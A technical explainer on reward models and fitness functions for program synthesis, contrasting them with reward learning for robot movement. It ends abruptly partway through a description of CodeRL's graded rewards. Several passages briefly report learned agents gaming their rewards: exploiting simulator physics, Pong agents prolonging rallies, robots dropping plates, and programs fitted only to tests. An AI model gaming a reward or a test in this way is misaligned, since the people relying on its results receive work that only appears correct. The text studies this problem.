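# Learning reward models for program synthesis

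## Programs, fitness functions and reward models

Program synthesis is the automatic production of a computer program that meets a specification. A search procedure or a trained model proposes candidate programs, and an evaluator runs each one and returns a score. The specification can be a few input-output examples, a description in ordinary language, a suite of tests, or a formal statement in logic. Methods that start from a formal statement usually guarantee some property of the finished program, but Mandal, Anderson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Fitness Functions for Machine Programming* that the computation they need can grow exponentially with program length. Examples and tests take much less computation to check, but they guarantee less because they cover only the inputs someone wrote down. A description in ordinary language usually needs accompanying tests because an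 evaluator cannot run the description itself.

In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a program must turn the list [−2, 10, 3, −4, 5, 2] into [20, 10, 6, 4]. One solution keeps the positive numbers, doubles them, sorts them and reverses the order. If the program keeps the negative numbers instead, it returns [−4, −8]. The two programs share three of their four instructions, but their outputs have no numbers in common.

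A program can also match the example by luck. Mandal and colleagues count two programs as equivalent under a set of examples $\{(I_j, O_j)\}$ when both return $O_j$ on every input $I_j$. Here, a program that keeps the numbers greater than 1, rather than the positive ones, is equivalent to the correct candidate, though the two disagree on any list that contains a 1. A synthesizer that has only examples can check only this kind of equivalence.

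Checking every program is rarely feasible. The small list-processing language in this work has 41 functions, which form about 2.8 million sequences of four functions and about 13 quadrillion sequences of ten. A search through a space that large needs a score that separates promising wrong programs from unpromising ones.

### Fitness and reward

A fitness function is the evaluator's score for how good a finished candidate is for the task. A reward is the number that a learning algorithm is designed to increase. People often use the same number for both, which makes the distinction easy to miss.

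The clearest separation of the two comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks its actions) to collect more of them. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked where the rewards should come from. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, restate their question as the reward design problem, for a system in which a language model writes reward functions as code. The problem has four parts:

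- a world model $M$, made up of the possible states, the available actions and a rule for how actions change the state;
- a space $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions;
- a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy that it has trained on $R$ in that world;
- a fitness function $F$, which maps a policy to a number. The designer can query $F$ by submitting a policy, and has no other access to it.

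The designer then looks for the reward whose trained policy has the highest fitness:

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

The agent trains on $R$ throughout. $F$ enters only afterwards, when the designer evaluates the result.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a simulation in which setting $R$ equal to $F$ led to lower fitness than another choice of $R$. An agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after drinking it became thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each a table with one number for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and measured the fitness that an agent reached over 75,000 steps.

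The best reward table gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only. The difference is a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, which the fitness function does not include. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent drank so much that it ate too little.

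In a companion experiment, food appeared in boxes only during the second half of the agent's life, so fitness stayed at zero for the first 10,000 steps whatever the agent did. The best reward function gave a slightly higher reward for being hungry with a box half open than for the other hungry states. An agent trained on it had already learned to open boxes by the time they contained food.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that this advantage is partly a matter of definition. The space $\mathcal{R}$ includes the fitness-based reward, so the best member of $\mathcal{R}$ can never do worse. This guarantee doesn't extend to a reward picked because it sounded helpful. It covers only the best reward, which someone still has to find. The researchers found good rewards by simulating agents under thousands of alternatives.

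Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a reward different from the designer's objective can help because the learner is limited. In one of their worlds, a simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm that it could not see until it stood on it. A bird that acted at random ate 0.0060 worms per step. A bird that learned from the designer's objective, one point per worm, ate fewer than 0.00001. With a reward that mostly favoured actions it had not taken recently, the bird ate 0.0745, compared with 0.1153 for an agent that remembered where it had looked. In a version where the bird could see the worm and plan the eight steps needed to reach it from anywhere, no alternative reward did better than the designer's objective. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally, so a separate reward becomes less useful as the learner improves.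 Their worlds are tiny, and they built most of them to expose one particular limit, so the experiments show that the effect exists but give little evidence of its usual size.

$R^*$ depends on $\mathcal{A}_M$ as well as on the task, so a reward that suits one learning algorithm may work badly with another. Ma and colleagues note that, in practice, a reward can perform very differently even under the same algorithm when the settings change.

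### When the thing scored is a program

When a language model writes code, it is the policy, and each action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The world model is almost trivial, since each token is added to the end of the text. An evaluator usually can't run the program until it is complete, so the reward tends to come once, at the end.

In the reward design problem, $F$ scores a policy, while in program synthesis the evaluator scores a single program. A natural way to connect the two is to define the fitness of a code-writing policy as the expected fitness of the programs it writes. But a high average is not always what a person needs. For example, someone who wants one fast sorting routine can accept a thousand bad candidates to get an excellent one.

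The usual score is an execution reward, computed by running the program, usually against tests. A binary reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise; the pass ratio is the share of tests that pass. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such tool-based checks from scores that measure similarity to a reference solution and from learned evaluators. Learned evaluators include the reward model, a learned function that predicts a score for a candidate. A reward model is therefore distinct from both fitness and reward. It can supply the reward during training, or it can rank finished candidates without being used in training.

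### Three uses of a score

A genetic algorithm uses the score to select programs. Mandal and colleagues' procedure starts from a population of random programs of fixed length and stops if any of them reproduces the examples. Otherwise, the best-scoring programs, for instance the top 20%, pass unchanged into the next generation. The rest of that generation comes from crossover, which joins the front of one program to the back of another at a random point, and from mutation, which replaces one function with another. The algorithm draws the parents by "roulette wheel" selection, with probability proportional to their scores. A binary reward can't guide this selection, because every wrong program scores 0 and the search stops once a correct one is found.

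Best-of-N selection samples N candidates from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. *CodeScaler* (2026), which presents a reward model for code, classes this as test-time scaling. Suppose a model writes a correct program one time in ten. If the samples are independent, sixteen of them include at least one correct program about 81% of the time. A random pick from the sixteen is still right only 10% of the time, so any improvement from 10% towards 81% depends on the score. The order of the other fifteen candidates doesn't matter, but the selection fails if even one wrong program scores higher than every correct one.

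Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The common method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO does without it. For each problem the policy writes a group of $G$ answers (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the method computes an advantage:

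$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives the same advantage. The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model.

If two of eight programs pass under a binary reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +2.65, so a success has more weight in the update when successes are rare. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. A small constant in the denominator, which *OR Else* (2026) writes as $\delta$, prevents a division by zero. The advantages are then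 zero, and the problem contributes nothing to that part of the update. *OR Else* also describes Dr. GRPO, a later variant which corrects a bias that can favour ever longer responses.

The formula also gives the same advantages if you add 5 to every score in the group or multiply every score by 100. The advantages depend only on how the scores of the candidates for one problem compare with each other.

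### Learning a reward model from pairs

Comparisons are also what most reward models learn from. The standard tool is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a problem $q$ and two candidate programs, a better one $c^+$ and a worse one $c^-$, the reward model $r$ assigns a number to each, and the model turns the two numbers into a probability that $c^+$ is the preferred one:

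$$P(c^+ \succ c^- \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c^+)}}{e^{r(q,c^+)} + e^{r(q,c^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(q,c^+) - r(q,c^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(q,c^+)}$ gives the form on the right. Training picks the reward model that makes the recorded preferences most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(q,c^+) - r(q,c^-)\big)$$

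Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the better program scores 2 higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore have the most influence on training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model as a language model with one small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single number.

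Preferences can come from test results instead of people. *AceCoder* (2025) sampled 16 programs for each question from a code model and used test results to build about 300,000 pairs from 46,618 questions. It dropped questions that yielded no suitable pair. It used the resulting reward model for best-of-N selection and as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the alternative was a binary reward from the tests.

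The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one problem leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 3 on one problem is therefore no evidence that the program is better than one that scores 1 on another problem, and neither score is a probability of being correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measuring device. The unknown constant is harmless in best-of-N selection and GRPO because both compare candidates for the same problem, so it cancels. It matters when accepting every program above a fixed score.

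The model also handles ties poorly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it forces a strict preference. But two programs commonly both pass every test.

The alternative is to label each program by itself as correct or incorrect and train the model to predict the label. Its output is then at least meant as a probability, and the training needs no pairs. *MARTI-MARS$^2$* (2026) compares both approaches on code, with a squared error on pass/fail labels for one reward model and the Bradley-Terry loss for the other. (A model that learns from pairs of one correct and one incorrect program still belongs with the Bradley-Terry models, even though its labels come from tests.)

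### History

John Holland described genetic algorithms in 1975, and in the early 1990s John Koza extended the idea to whole programs, calling it genetic programming. In 2010 *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* applied the technique to reward functions, making it an early relative of Eureka. In 2017 Balog and colleagues published DeepCoder, which used a neural network. According to Mandal and colleagues, the network learned to predict from input-output examples which functions a program was likely to contain. CodeRL, published by Le and colleagues in 2022, trained a code-writing language model on test outcomes, with graded penalties for different kinds of failure. The list language of Mandal and colleagues follows DeepCoder's, and training on test outcomes became common practice under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek-R1 then applied group-relative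 training to reasoning on a larger scale. For programs written from a text description, Masud and colleagues, who reviewed more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025, recommend basing the reward on execution wherever tests exist.

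## How scoring programs differs from scoring movement

Researchers developed several standard reward-learning methods in continuous control, where a policy moves a simulated or real body by setting the forces at its joints many times a second. Whether one of these methods also works for programs depends on how scores behave in the two settings. The table gives the usual case for each setting and an exception.

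| Property | Movement | Programs | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the score arrives | At every time step | Once, when the program is complete | Robot tasks with one success signal per attempt |
| Effect of a small change | Usually a small change in score | Anything from no change to total failure | Contacts and success thresholds in control; running time in programs |
| Noise | Starting positions vary, and sensors make errors | The same program gives the same test results | Timing measurements; programs that use random numbers |
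| Cost of a score | Low in simulation, high on a real robot | Low for short tests | Programs that take hours to evaluate |
| Source of the labels | A hand-written formula, or people who compare clips | Tests | Success checks in a simulator; people who judge readability |
| Equally right candidates | Many, but exact ties are rare | Unlimited, with exact ties | Control rewards with a flat top |
| Success elsewhere | Likely from nearby starting positions | No guarantee for nearby inputs | Movements with contacts; programs with a proof |

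### Rewards in the DeepMind Control Suite

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a collection of simulated bodies, including a pole on a cart, a cheetah and a humanoid, each with one or more tasks. Apart from one family of tasks, the reward at every step lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 at or near the goal. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the total lies between 0 and 1,000, and researchers can average it across tasks. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020), a later description of the software, adds that a total of 1,000 is usually out of reach, but that a total below 800 is certainly suboptimal.

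Most of these rewards come from one helper, the tolerance function. It takes a measured quantity, such as the height of the torso, and an interval of acceptable values. Inside the interval it returns 1. Outside, it returns 0 unless the designer sets a margin, in which case the value falls smoothly with distance and reaches a chosen level $v$ at the margin $m$. A bell-shaped curve that fits this description, for a distance $d$ outside the interval, is

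$$r(d) = v^{(d/m)^2}$$

Averages and products of such terms also stay between 0 and 1, so a designer can combine several requirements without rescaling anything.

The suite also contains tasks with no margin. In one, the reward is 1 while a pendulum is within 30° of vertical and 0 otherwise. In another, a two-jointed arm gets a reward of 1 only while its tip is inside a target. *V-Simba* (2026), a paper on control from camera images, still calls the suite a standard benchmark but leaves out its easy tasks as not challenging enough.

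### One wrong comparison and one wrong angle

Insertion sort moves each number to the left while the number before it is larger. If a programmer reverses that one comparison, the routine sorts in descending order. Suppose there are 20 tests: an empty list, a list with a single number, and 18 shuffled lists of distinct numbers. The reversed routine passes the first two and fails the rest. Its binary reward drops from 1 to 0 and its pass ratio from 1 to 0.1.

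A more forgiving score, such as the number of pairs of numbers that come out in the right order, would make this worse. The reversed routine would get zero on all 18 lists, while a routine that returned its input unchanged would get about half. But if the programmer instead changes "larger" to "larger or equal", the routine still passes every test, because swapping two equal numbers doesn't change the list.

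If an arm that measures one metre from shoulder to fingertip should touch a point, an error of one degree at the shoulder moves the fingertip by about 1.7 cm. Under the bell curve above, with a margin of 10 cm and $v = 0.1$, this error lowers the reward from 1 to 0.93. An error of half a degree lowers the reward by about 0.02, and an error of two degrees lowers it by about 0.24. If the policy observes the arm's position, it can also correct the error at the next step, whereas the sorting routine repeats its mistake at every comparison.

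A reward model that assumes similar candidates deserve similar scores obeys something like

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L \cdot d(x, x')$$

where $d$ measures how different two candidates are and $L$ limits how fast the score can change. For the arm, a modest $L$ is enough. For the two sorting routines, which are one character apart, a Bradley-Terry model needs a score difference of $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ to prefer the correct one with 99% probability, so $L$ must be at least 4.6 per character. Two programs that differ by 100 characters could then differ by 460 in score. At that point the assumption rules out almost nothing, and a label on one program is little guide to its neighbours. With $L = 0.1$, on the other hand, the model could never prefer the correct routine with more than about 52% probability. Best-of-N selection often has to choose between near-copies like these.

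The argument depends on measuring $d$ in characters, but a trained model need not measure it that way. It could learn a representation that places merge sort and insertion sort close together and the reversed routine far from both, though it has to learn this from examples. In control, the reward model's input is usually the movement itself, as observations and actions, while for code it is usually the program's text, which is more like the weights of the control policy. Part of the contrast therefore comes from researchers' choice of input. A model that also received the program's outputs would easily detect a descending list, but this requires running the program first.

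Small changes in movement can also change the result abruptly. A gripper that closes one centimetre short of a cup picks up nothing. The arm in the Control Suite loses its whole reward when its tip crosses the edge of the target. Conversely, the speed of a correct program can vary gradually. A matrix multiplication that processes its data in blocks of 60 numbers may run nearly as fast as one that uses blocks of 64, and a score for speed would give them similar values. This score is useful only for comparing correct programs, and replacing the algorithm can still change it abruptly.

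### Learning a reward from short clips

A tolerance function requires someone to express the goal as a measurable quantity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) removed that requirement by asking people to compare video clips of one to two seconds. Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy acted and learned from the rewards that a reward model predicted. The second chose pairs of clips and showed them to a person, who picked the better one, called them equally good, or said they couldn't be compared. The third retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, except for pairs the person couldn't compare.

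The model predicts a reward $r(o_t, a_t)$ for each observation and action, and adds these up over a clip. For clips $A$ and $B$,

$$R(A) = \sum_{t \in A} r(o_t, a_t), \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with clips in place of programs. When a person calls two clips equally good, the label gives each a weight of one half, and the loss becomes $-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(z) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-z)$ with $z = R(A) - R(B)$. This loss is smallest at $z = 0$, so training on a tie pulls the two scores together. The same label would suit two programs that both pass every test.

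Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which turns the predicted probability $P$ into $0.9P + 0.05$. A label that contradicts a confident prediction then adds at most $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ to the loss. Without the adjustment, one careless answer about an obvious pair could add far more.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so 700 took less than an hour. With 1,400 artificial labels computed from the true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained directly on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

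The researchers used 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, with mixed results. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. They also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function.

On the robotics tasks, the evidence for human labels is weaker than the evidence for artificial labels, because each human-labelled curve comes from a single run and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the eight tasks.

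In further experiments, collecting all the comparisons at the start of training produced a reward model that captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. Comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips for the same number of labels. On the control tasks, training on comparisons worked much better than training on the true total reward of each clip, probably because those totals varied so much in size.

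The design relies on judging short segments and learning from few labels, and both are hard to do with programs. A person can judge a one-second clip of running without seeing the rest, but a dozen tokens from the middle of a sorting routine have no clear value until the routine is complete. Rewards for unfinished programs try to get around this. A movement can be learned from 700 labels only because the model extends each judgement to similar movements.

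Christiano and colleagues trained a new reward model for each task, whereas AceCoder's reward model covers tens of thousands of questions, with about six pairs for each. A reward model for code therefore has to learn how to score programs for one problem mostly from other problems.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*PrefO2O* (2026) still uses the comparison formula, with a label for indifference. Other researchers have changed what people compare and how the policy uses their answers.

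One difficulty is that people judge clips while the policy learns from single steps. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch makes it hard to tell which step deserves credit. Their method updates the policy from the advantage of a whole segment, and they report better results than earlier methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the policy's own probability of producing a trajectory as the score in the comparison, which lets people judge either single states or complete trajectories.

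The labels have changed as well. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which reads images and text, ranks lists of clips in place of a person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses good-or-bad labels on single clips from users with different tastes. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats the moment when a person takes over the robot's controls as a preference, and uses that preference alongside the task reward.

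*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) kept pairwise comparisons but let people name what they were comparing, such as speed or carefulness. For a task of putting toast on a plate, people gave more than 1,477 labels to 295 pairs, under 41 names. Across four tasks on real robots, with 20 attempts per method and task, the method beat the next best by 38 percentage points on average. In a simulated task of rearranging objects, it succeeded 84% of the time, against 79% for a single overall preference with the same number of comparisons, a difference within the stated errors.

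Their experiments also showed a drawback of learning only from success or failure. Robots trained this way put plates and cutlery in the right places, but often dropped the plates.

### Timing, cost and noise

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and explains why robotics lacks the well-defined, easy-to-run checks of mathematics and code. Success is often a matter of degree, and a robot has to infer it from imperfect sensors. Each attempt takes physical time, and a check often has to come before the task ends because one wrong action can break the hardware.

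Most of these reasons apply to real robots but not to simulated ones. A simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so a few lines of code can check whether the cup is on the shelf with almost no computation. Wan and colleagues describe SimpleVLA-RL, which trains a robot policy with GRPO using only this kind of check as the reward, one bit per attempt. It reached near-perfect performance starting from a single demonstration per task. This closely resembles training a code model with a binary reward from tests.

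Scoring a program can also take a lot of computation. In Eureka, each candidate program is a reward function for a robot, and scoring it requires a full training run.

The starting state of a Control Suite task varies between episodes, so the same policy gets a somewhat different total each time, and an agent can't succeed by memorizing one sequence of actions. By contrast, a program that uses no random numbers gives the same outputs on the same tests every time, although its running time still varies.

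Tests also give wrong results, but a test that wrongly accepts a program will accept it again each time it is run. Averaging over several runs, which reduces the noise in a control score, therefore does not correct this kind of error.

### Many right answers and untested cases

Most control tasks have many good solutions. Tassa and colleagues note that their humanoid can meet its speed target by running backwards or sideways. In program synthesis, every solvable problem has unlimited solutions, because adding an instruction with no effect to a correct program gives another correct program with exactly the same test score. Exact ties are less common in control, but tolerance functions are designed to create them by giving full reward to every value in a target range, so extra height adds nothing once the torso is high enough.

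A robot arm that reaches its target from two nearby starting positions will usually reach it from the positions in between. But a program that works on inputs of two sizes can still fail on a size between them, and tests often miss such failures. For example, a merge sort that drops a number when it splits a list of odd length can pass every test on lists of 8 or 16 numbers, which halve evenly all the way down, and fail on a list of 9.

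A control policy that succeeds in simulation may fail on a real robot with different masses and friction, whereas the program that passes the tests is usually the same one that people then run. Similarly, a proof about a program can cover every possible input, while the robot safety proofs that Wan and colleagues describe cover every trajectory only for the assumed model of the robot's dynamics.

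A robot can also pass a check on the final state and still do the task badly, as with the dropped plates. Tassa and colleagues warn that learning agents are very good at finding and exploiting instabilities in simulated physics. Both settings are therefore open to reward hacking.

### Pass-or-fail tests for a walking robot

Tests might define the goal for movement, as they can for programs. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) replaces the hand-written reward with two sets of tests on whole trajectories, so nobody has to choose reward weights. Pass-fail tests define success, and indicative tests return a number that guides learning. For a simulated walker that should run, the pass-fail tests require an upright torso and a torso height of at least 1.2 at every step, and a mean speed of at least 8. The indicative tests count the steps that meet each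 torso requirement and measure the mean speed.

To learn from the tests, the method compares two trajectories by these rules, in order:

1. If both pass every pass-fail test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests wins.
3. If the numbers are equal, the method goes through the tests from the hardest to the easiest, judged by past pass rates, and the first difference decides.
4. If the trajectories pass the same tests, the method goes through the indicative tests, starting with the one that past results suggest is least optimized. The higher value wins.
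5. If nothing separates them, they tie.

The results become labels for a Bradley-Terry loss, without any human comparisons. One network learns to turn the indicative test results into a score for the whole trajectory, and a second splits that score into rewards for single steps. The policy trains on those rewards with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which also favours varied actions.

Yu and colleagues prove a theorem about the score $R(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$. Suppose $R$ never increases as a trajectory gets further from the set of trajectories that pass every test. Their idealized training step turns a policy $\pi_1$ into

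$$\pi_2(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_1(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the step favours variety and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories near the passing set gain probability relative to distant ones, so the policy moves closer to the set of policies that always pass. The theorem states that $\pi_2$ is strictly closer, but the proof shows only that it is no further away. The weaker version is the right one: a constant $R$ meets the condition and leaves the policy unchanged.

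The larger gap is between the theorem and the method. Nobody knows the distance to the passing set, so the method uses the five rules instead, which can be wrong. A walker that stands still passes two of the three tests, while one that runs at 7.9 and lets its torso dip to 1.19 for a single step passes only one. The rules rank the first higher, though the second is arguably much closer to success. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a heuristic and needs a stronger theoretical basis.

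On the Control Suite, with ten random seeds, the test-driven method matched or beat SAC trained on the suite's own rewards, although it learned more slowly at first. The running walker shows the difference best. With the hand-written reward, the walker reached a speed of 6.80, but its torso height averaged only 1.12. With one version of the test-driven method, it reached 6.78 with a torso height of 1.30. Both failed the speed test, which required a speed of 8.

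Yu and colleagues give different speed targets for a cheetah and a four-legged robot in their results than in their test definitions, so it is unclear which of these policies passed. When they replaced SAC with PPO, the method did about as well as the hand-written reward on some tasks and clearly worse on others.

Even for movement, pass-fail tests don't guide learning alone. Yu and colleagues point out that small changes to the policy almost never change the number of passed tests, so that number doesn't show how to improve the policy. They can also use indicative tests because a moving body always has a speed and a height to measure. A failed program produces a wrong output, but the distance between that output and the right one can be misleading, as the reversed sorting routine shows.

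### Which differences are of kind

Scoring programs and scoring movement differ in degree in the timing of scores, the effort needed to get them, their noise and the source of the labels. Both settings have scores that take little effort and scores that take a lot, and SimpleVLA-RL shows that a robot task can have the same late, binary reward as a program. The number of right answers also differs in degree, since control tasks can have several equally good answers but programs have more.

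The effect of a small change differs in kind between programs and movement, at least when the reward model reads program text. A small change to a movement has a small effect except at particular boundaries, such as contacts and success thresholds. Away from those boundaries, a designer can measure the distance to the goal and add a margin. Counting the characters that separate a program from a correct one doesn't provide a comparable measure, because changing one character may have no effect on the program's behavior or alter it completely. Generalizing from tested to untested cases also differs in kind, because a program may treat two similar inputs differently.

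Methods that need only the order of the scores, such as the Bradley-Terry loss and GRPO, can therefore move from control to programs with little change. But the small number of labels that was enough for a backflip can't be expected to be enough for programs.

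## Turning test results into a reward

A suite of 20 tests returns 20 results for each program, but GRPO needs a single number. The simplest options are the binary reward, which gives credit only when every test passes, and the pass ratio, which is the fraction of tests that pass. Both assume the tests are correct and complete, so a wrong or missing test distorts either one.

### When every sample fails

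The binary reward rarely favours a bad program if the tests are good. Its weakness is that on hard problems it often gives the policy nothing to learn from. Suppose a policy solves a problem 5% of the time and draws 8 samples. All of them fail with probability

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

In about two groups out of three, all the rewards are equal, so the group-relative update is zero. The policy has to write about 24 programs, on average, to get one group with a nonzero update. For a problem that it solves 1% of the time, 92% of the groups produce no update.

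Larger groups are less likely to be empty. For a problem the policy solves 5% of the time, 44% of groups are empty with 16 samples and only 4% with 64, but the policy has to write and run eight times as many programs with 64 samples as with 8. Easy problems also produce empty groups, because every sample can pass. If the policy succeeds 95% of the time, all 8 samples pass in 66% of groups. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups of 8 are empty.

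An empty group wastes computation but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction, so one remedy is to choose better problems without changing the reward. *ASTOR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on four coding tasks and favours problems whose rewards vary within a group and whose average reward is rising. A binary reward varies most when half of the samples pass.

### Partial credit

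The other remedy is to use the pass ratio as the reward. Suppose eight failing programs pass 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 10 of 20 tests. Their pass ratios have a mean of 0.175 and a standard deviation of 0.164, so the best program gets an advantage of +1.98, the two that pass 6 tests get +0.76, and the rest get negative values. This gives the policy a learning signal even though none of the programs is correct.

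Whether the policy learns the right thing depends on why the programs pass. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime, and 16 of the 20 tests use numbers that are not. A program that always answers "not prime" has a pass ratio of 0.8. A program that searches properly for divisors but swaps the two answers at the end passes no tests, although swapping them back would fix it. In a group with four programs of each kind, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.4, so after normalization the four useless programs get +1 and the four nearly correct ones get −1. The binary reward would have given all eight programs the same score and left the policy unchanged.

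This group also has high variance, so a rule that favours problems with varied rewards would select it. Variance measures the size of the signal but not its direction.

Having a correct program in the group only partly solves the problem. If one program passes all 20 tests, one passes 19 and six pass none, the pass ratio gives the correct program +1.79 and the one that fails a single test +1.67. The binary reward gives them +2.65 and −0.38.

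The pass ratio can still train a model. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used it in *ExecVerify* with eight samples per problem, and a 7-billion-parameter model's average over nine code-generation scores rose from 51.0 to 53.9. Finding out whether a binary reward would have done as well requires an experiment that changes only the reward.

### A controlled comparison

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, did this with three base models of 4 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on 3,521 programming problems for 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem. For one model, they also replaced GRPO with RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

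The table shows the percentage of 403 test problems that the model solves with one program and with at least one of 16 programs.

| Base model and algorithm | 1 program, binary | 1 program, pass ratio | 16 programs, binary | 16 programs, pass ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
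| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first of these comparisons, the pass ratio led clearly early in training, but its lead later shrank to almost nothing. The model also learned to solve nearly the same training problems with either reward. Of the 3,521 problems, it solved 2,650 with both rewards, 774 with neither, and 97 with only one.

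A gap of two percentage points is about eight test problems, and all four comparisons use the same ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the pass ratio did not help much here, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

Two refinements didn't change this conclusion. Giving harder tests more weight gave 40.4% with one program and 55.3% with 16. Using the pass ratio for the first 256 steps and the binary reward afterwards gave 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as the binary reward alone. *CodeScaler* reports a similar result for learned rewards. Its reward model was slightly more useful for training when its labels were binary (an average of 38.56) than when they were pass ratios (37.94).

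Li and colleagues ruled out the obvious explanation, that the pass ratio is nearly binary because programs tend to pass all the tests or none. Among the groups with any signal, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards.

They then looked at the direction of the updates. For 392 problems on which every program in the group had failed, they obtained a correct solution from a stronger model and measured whether one small update from the pass ratios made that solution more probable. The update hardly raised the solution's probability, but the same kind of update raised it noticeably when they added a rewritten copy of the solution to the group.

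Training often encouraged unpromising programs while discouraging promising ones in the same group. DeepSeek-R1 compared every failed program with the correct solution and recorded what was wrong with it. In 318 of the 392 groups, some programs were promising because they needed only a small repair, while others were unpromising because they were too slow, fitted only the tests, or used a different algorithm. In 116 of those 318 groups, the best unpromising program passed more tests than the best promising one. In 225 of the 392 groups, an unpromising program had a positive advantage while a promising one had a negative advantage, as in the prime-number example.

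One problem is to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the *other* numbers, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the numbers into a single huge integer and divided it by each entry in turn. It passed 84% of the tests and then ran out of time. Another program kept the product small by taking remainders along the way, but it had a logical mistake. It passed fewer tests and got a lower advantage, although the judge rated it closer to the solution.

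These measurements probably exaggerate the conflict somewhat. The update counts as progress only if it makes one particular solution more probable, and the judge treats any other algorithm as unpromising, even if it could also solve the problem. The result may also not extend to much harder problems. With the binary reward, the first model solved 77% of its training problems at least once, so it had plenty of correct programs to learn from. A noisy early signal could be more useful where nearly every group is empty.

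### Graded levels

Partial credit can also depend on how a program fails. *CodeRL* (2022) gives a program $y$ one of four rewards:

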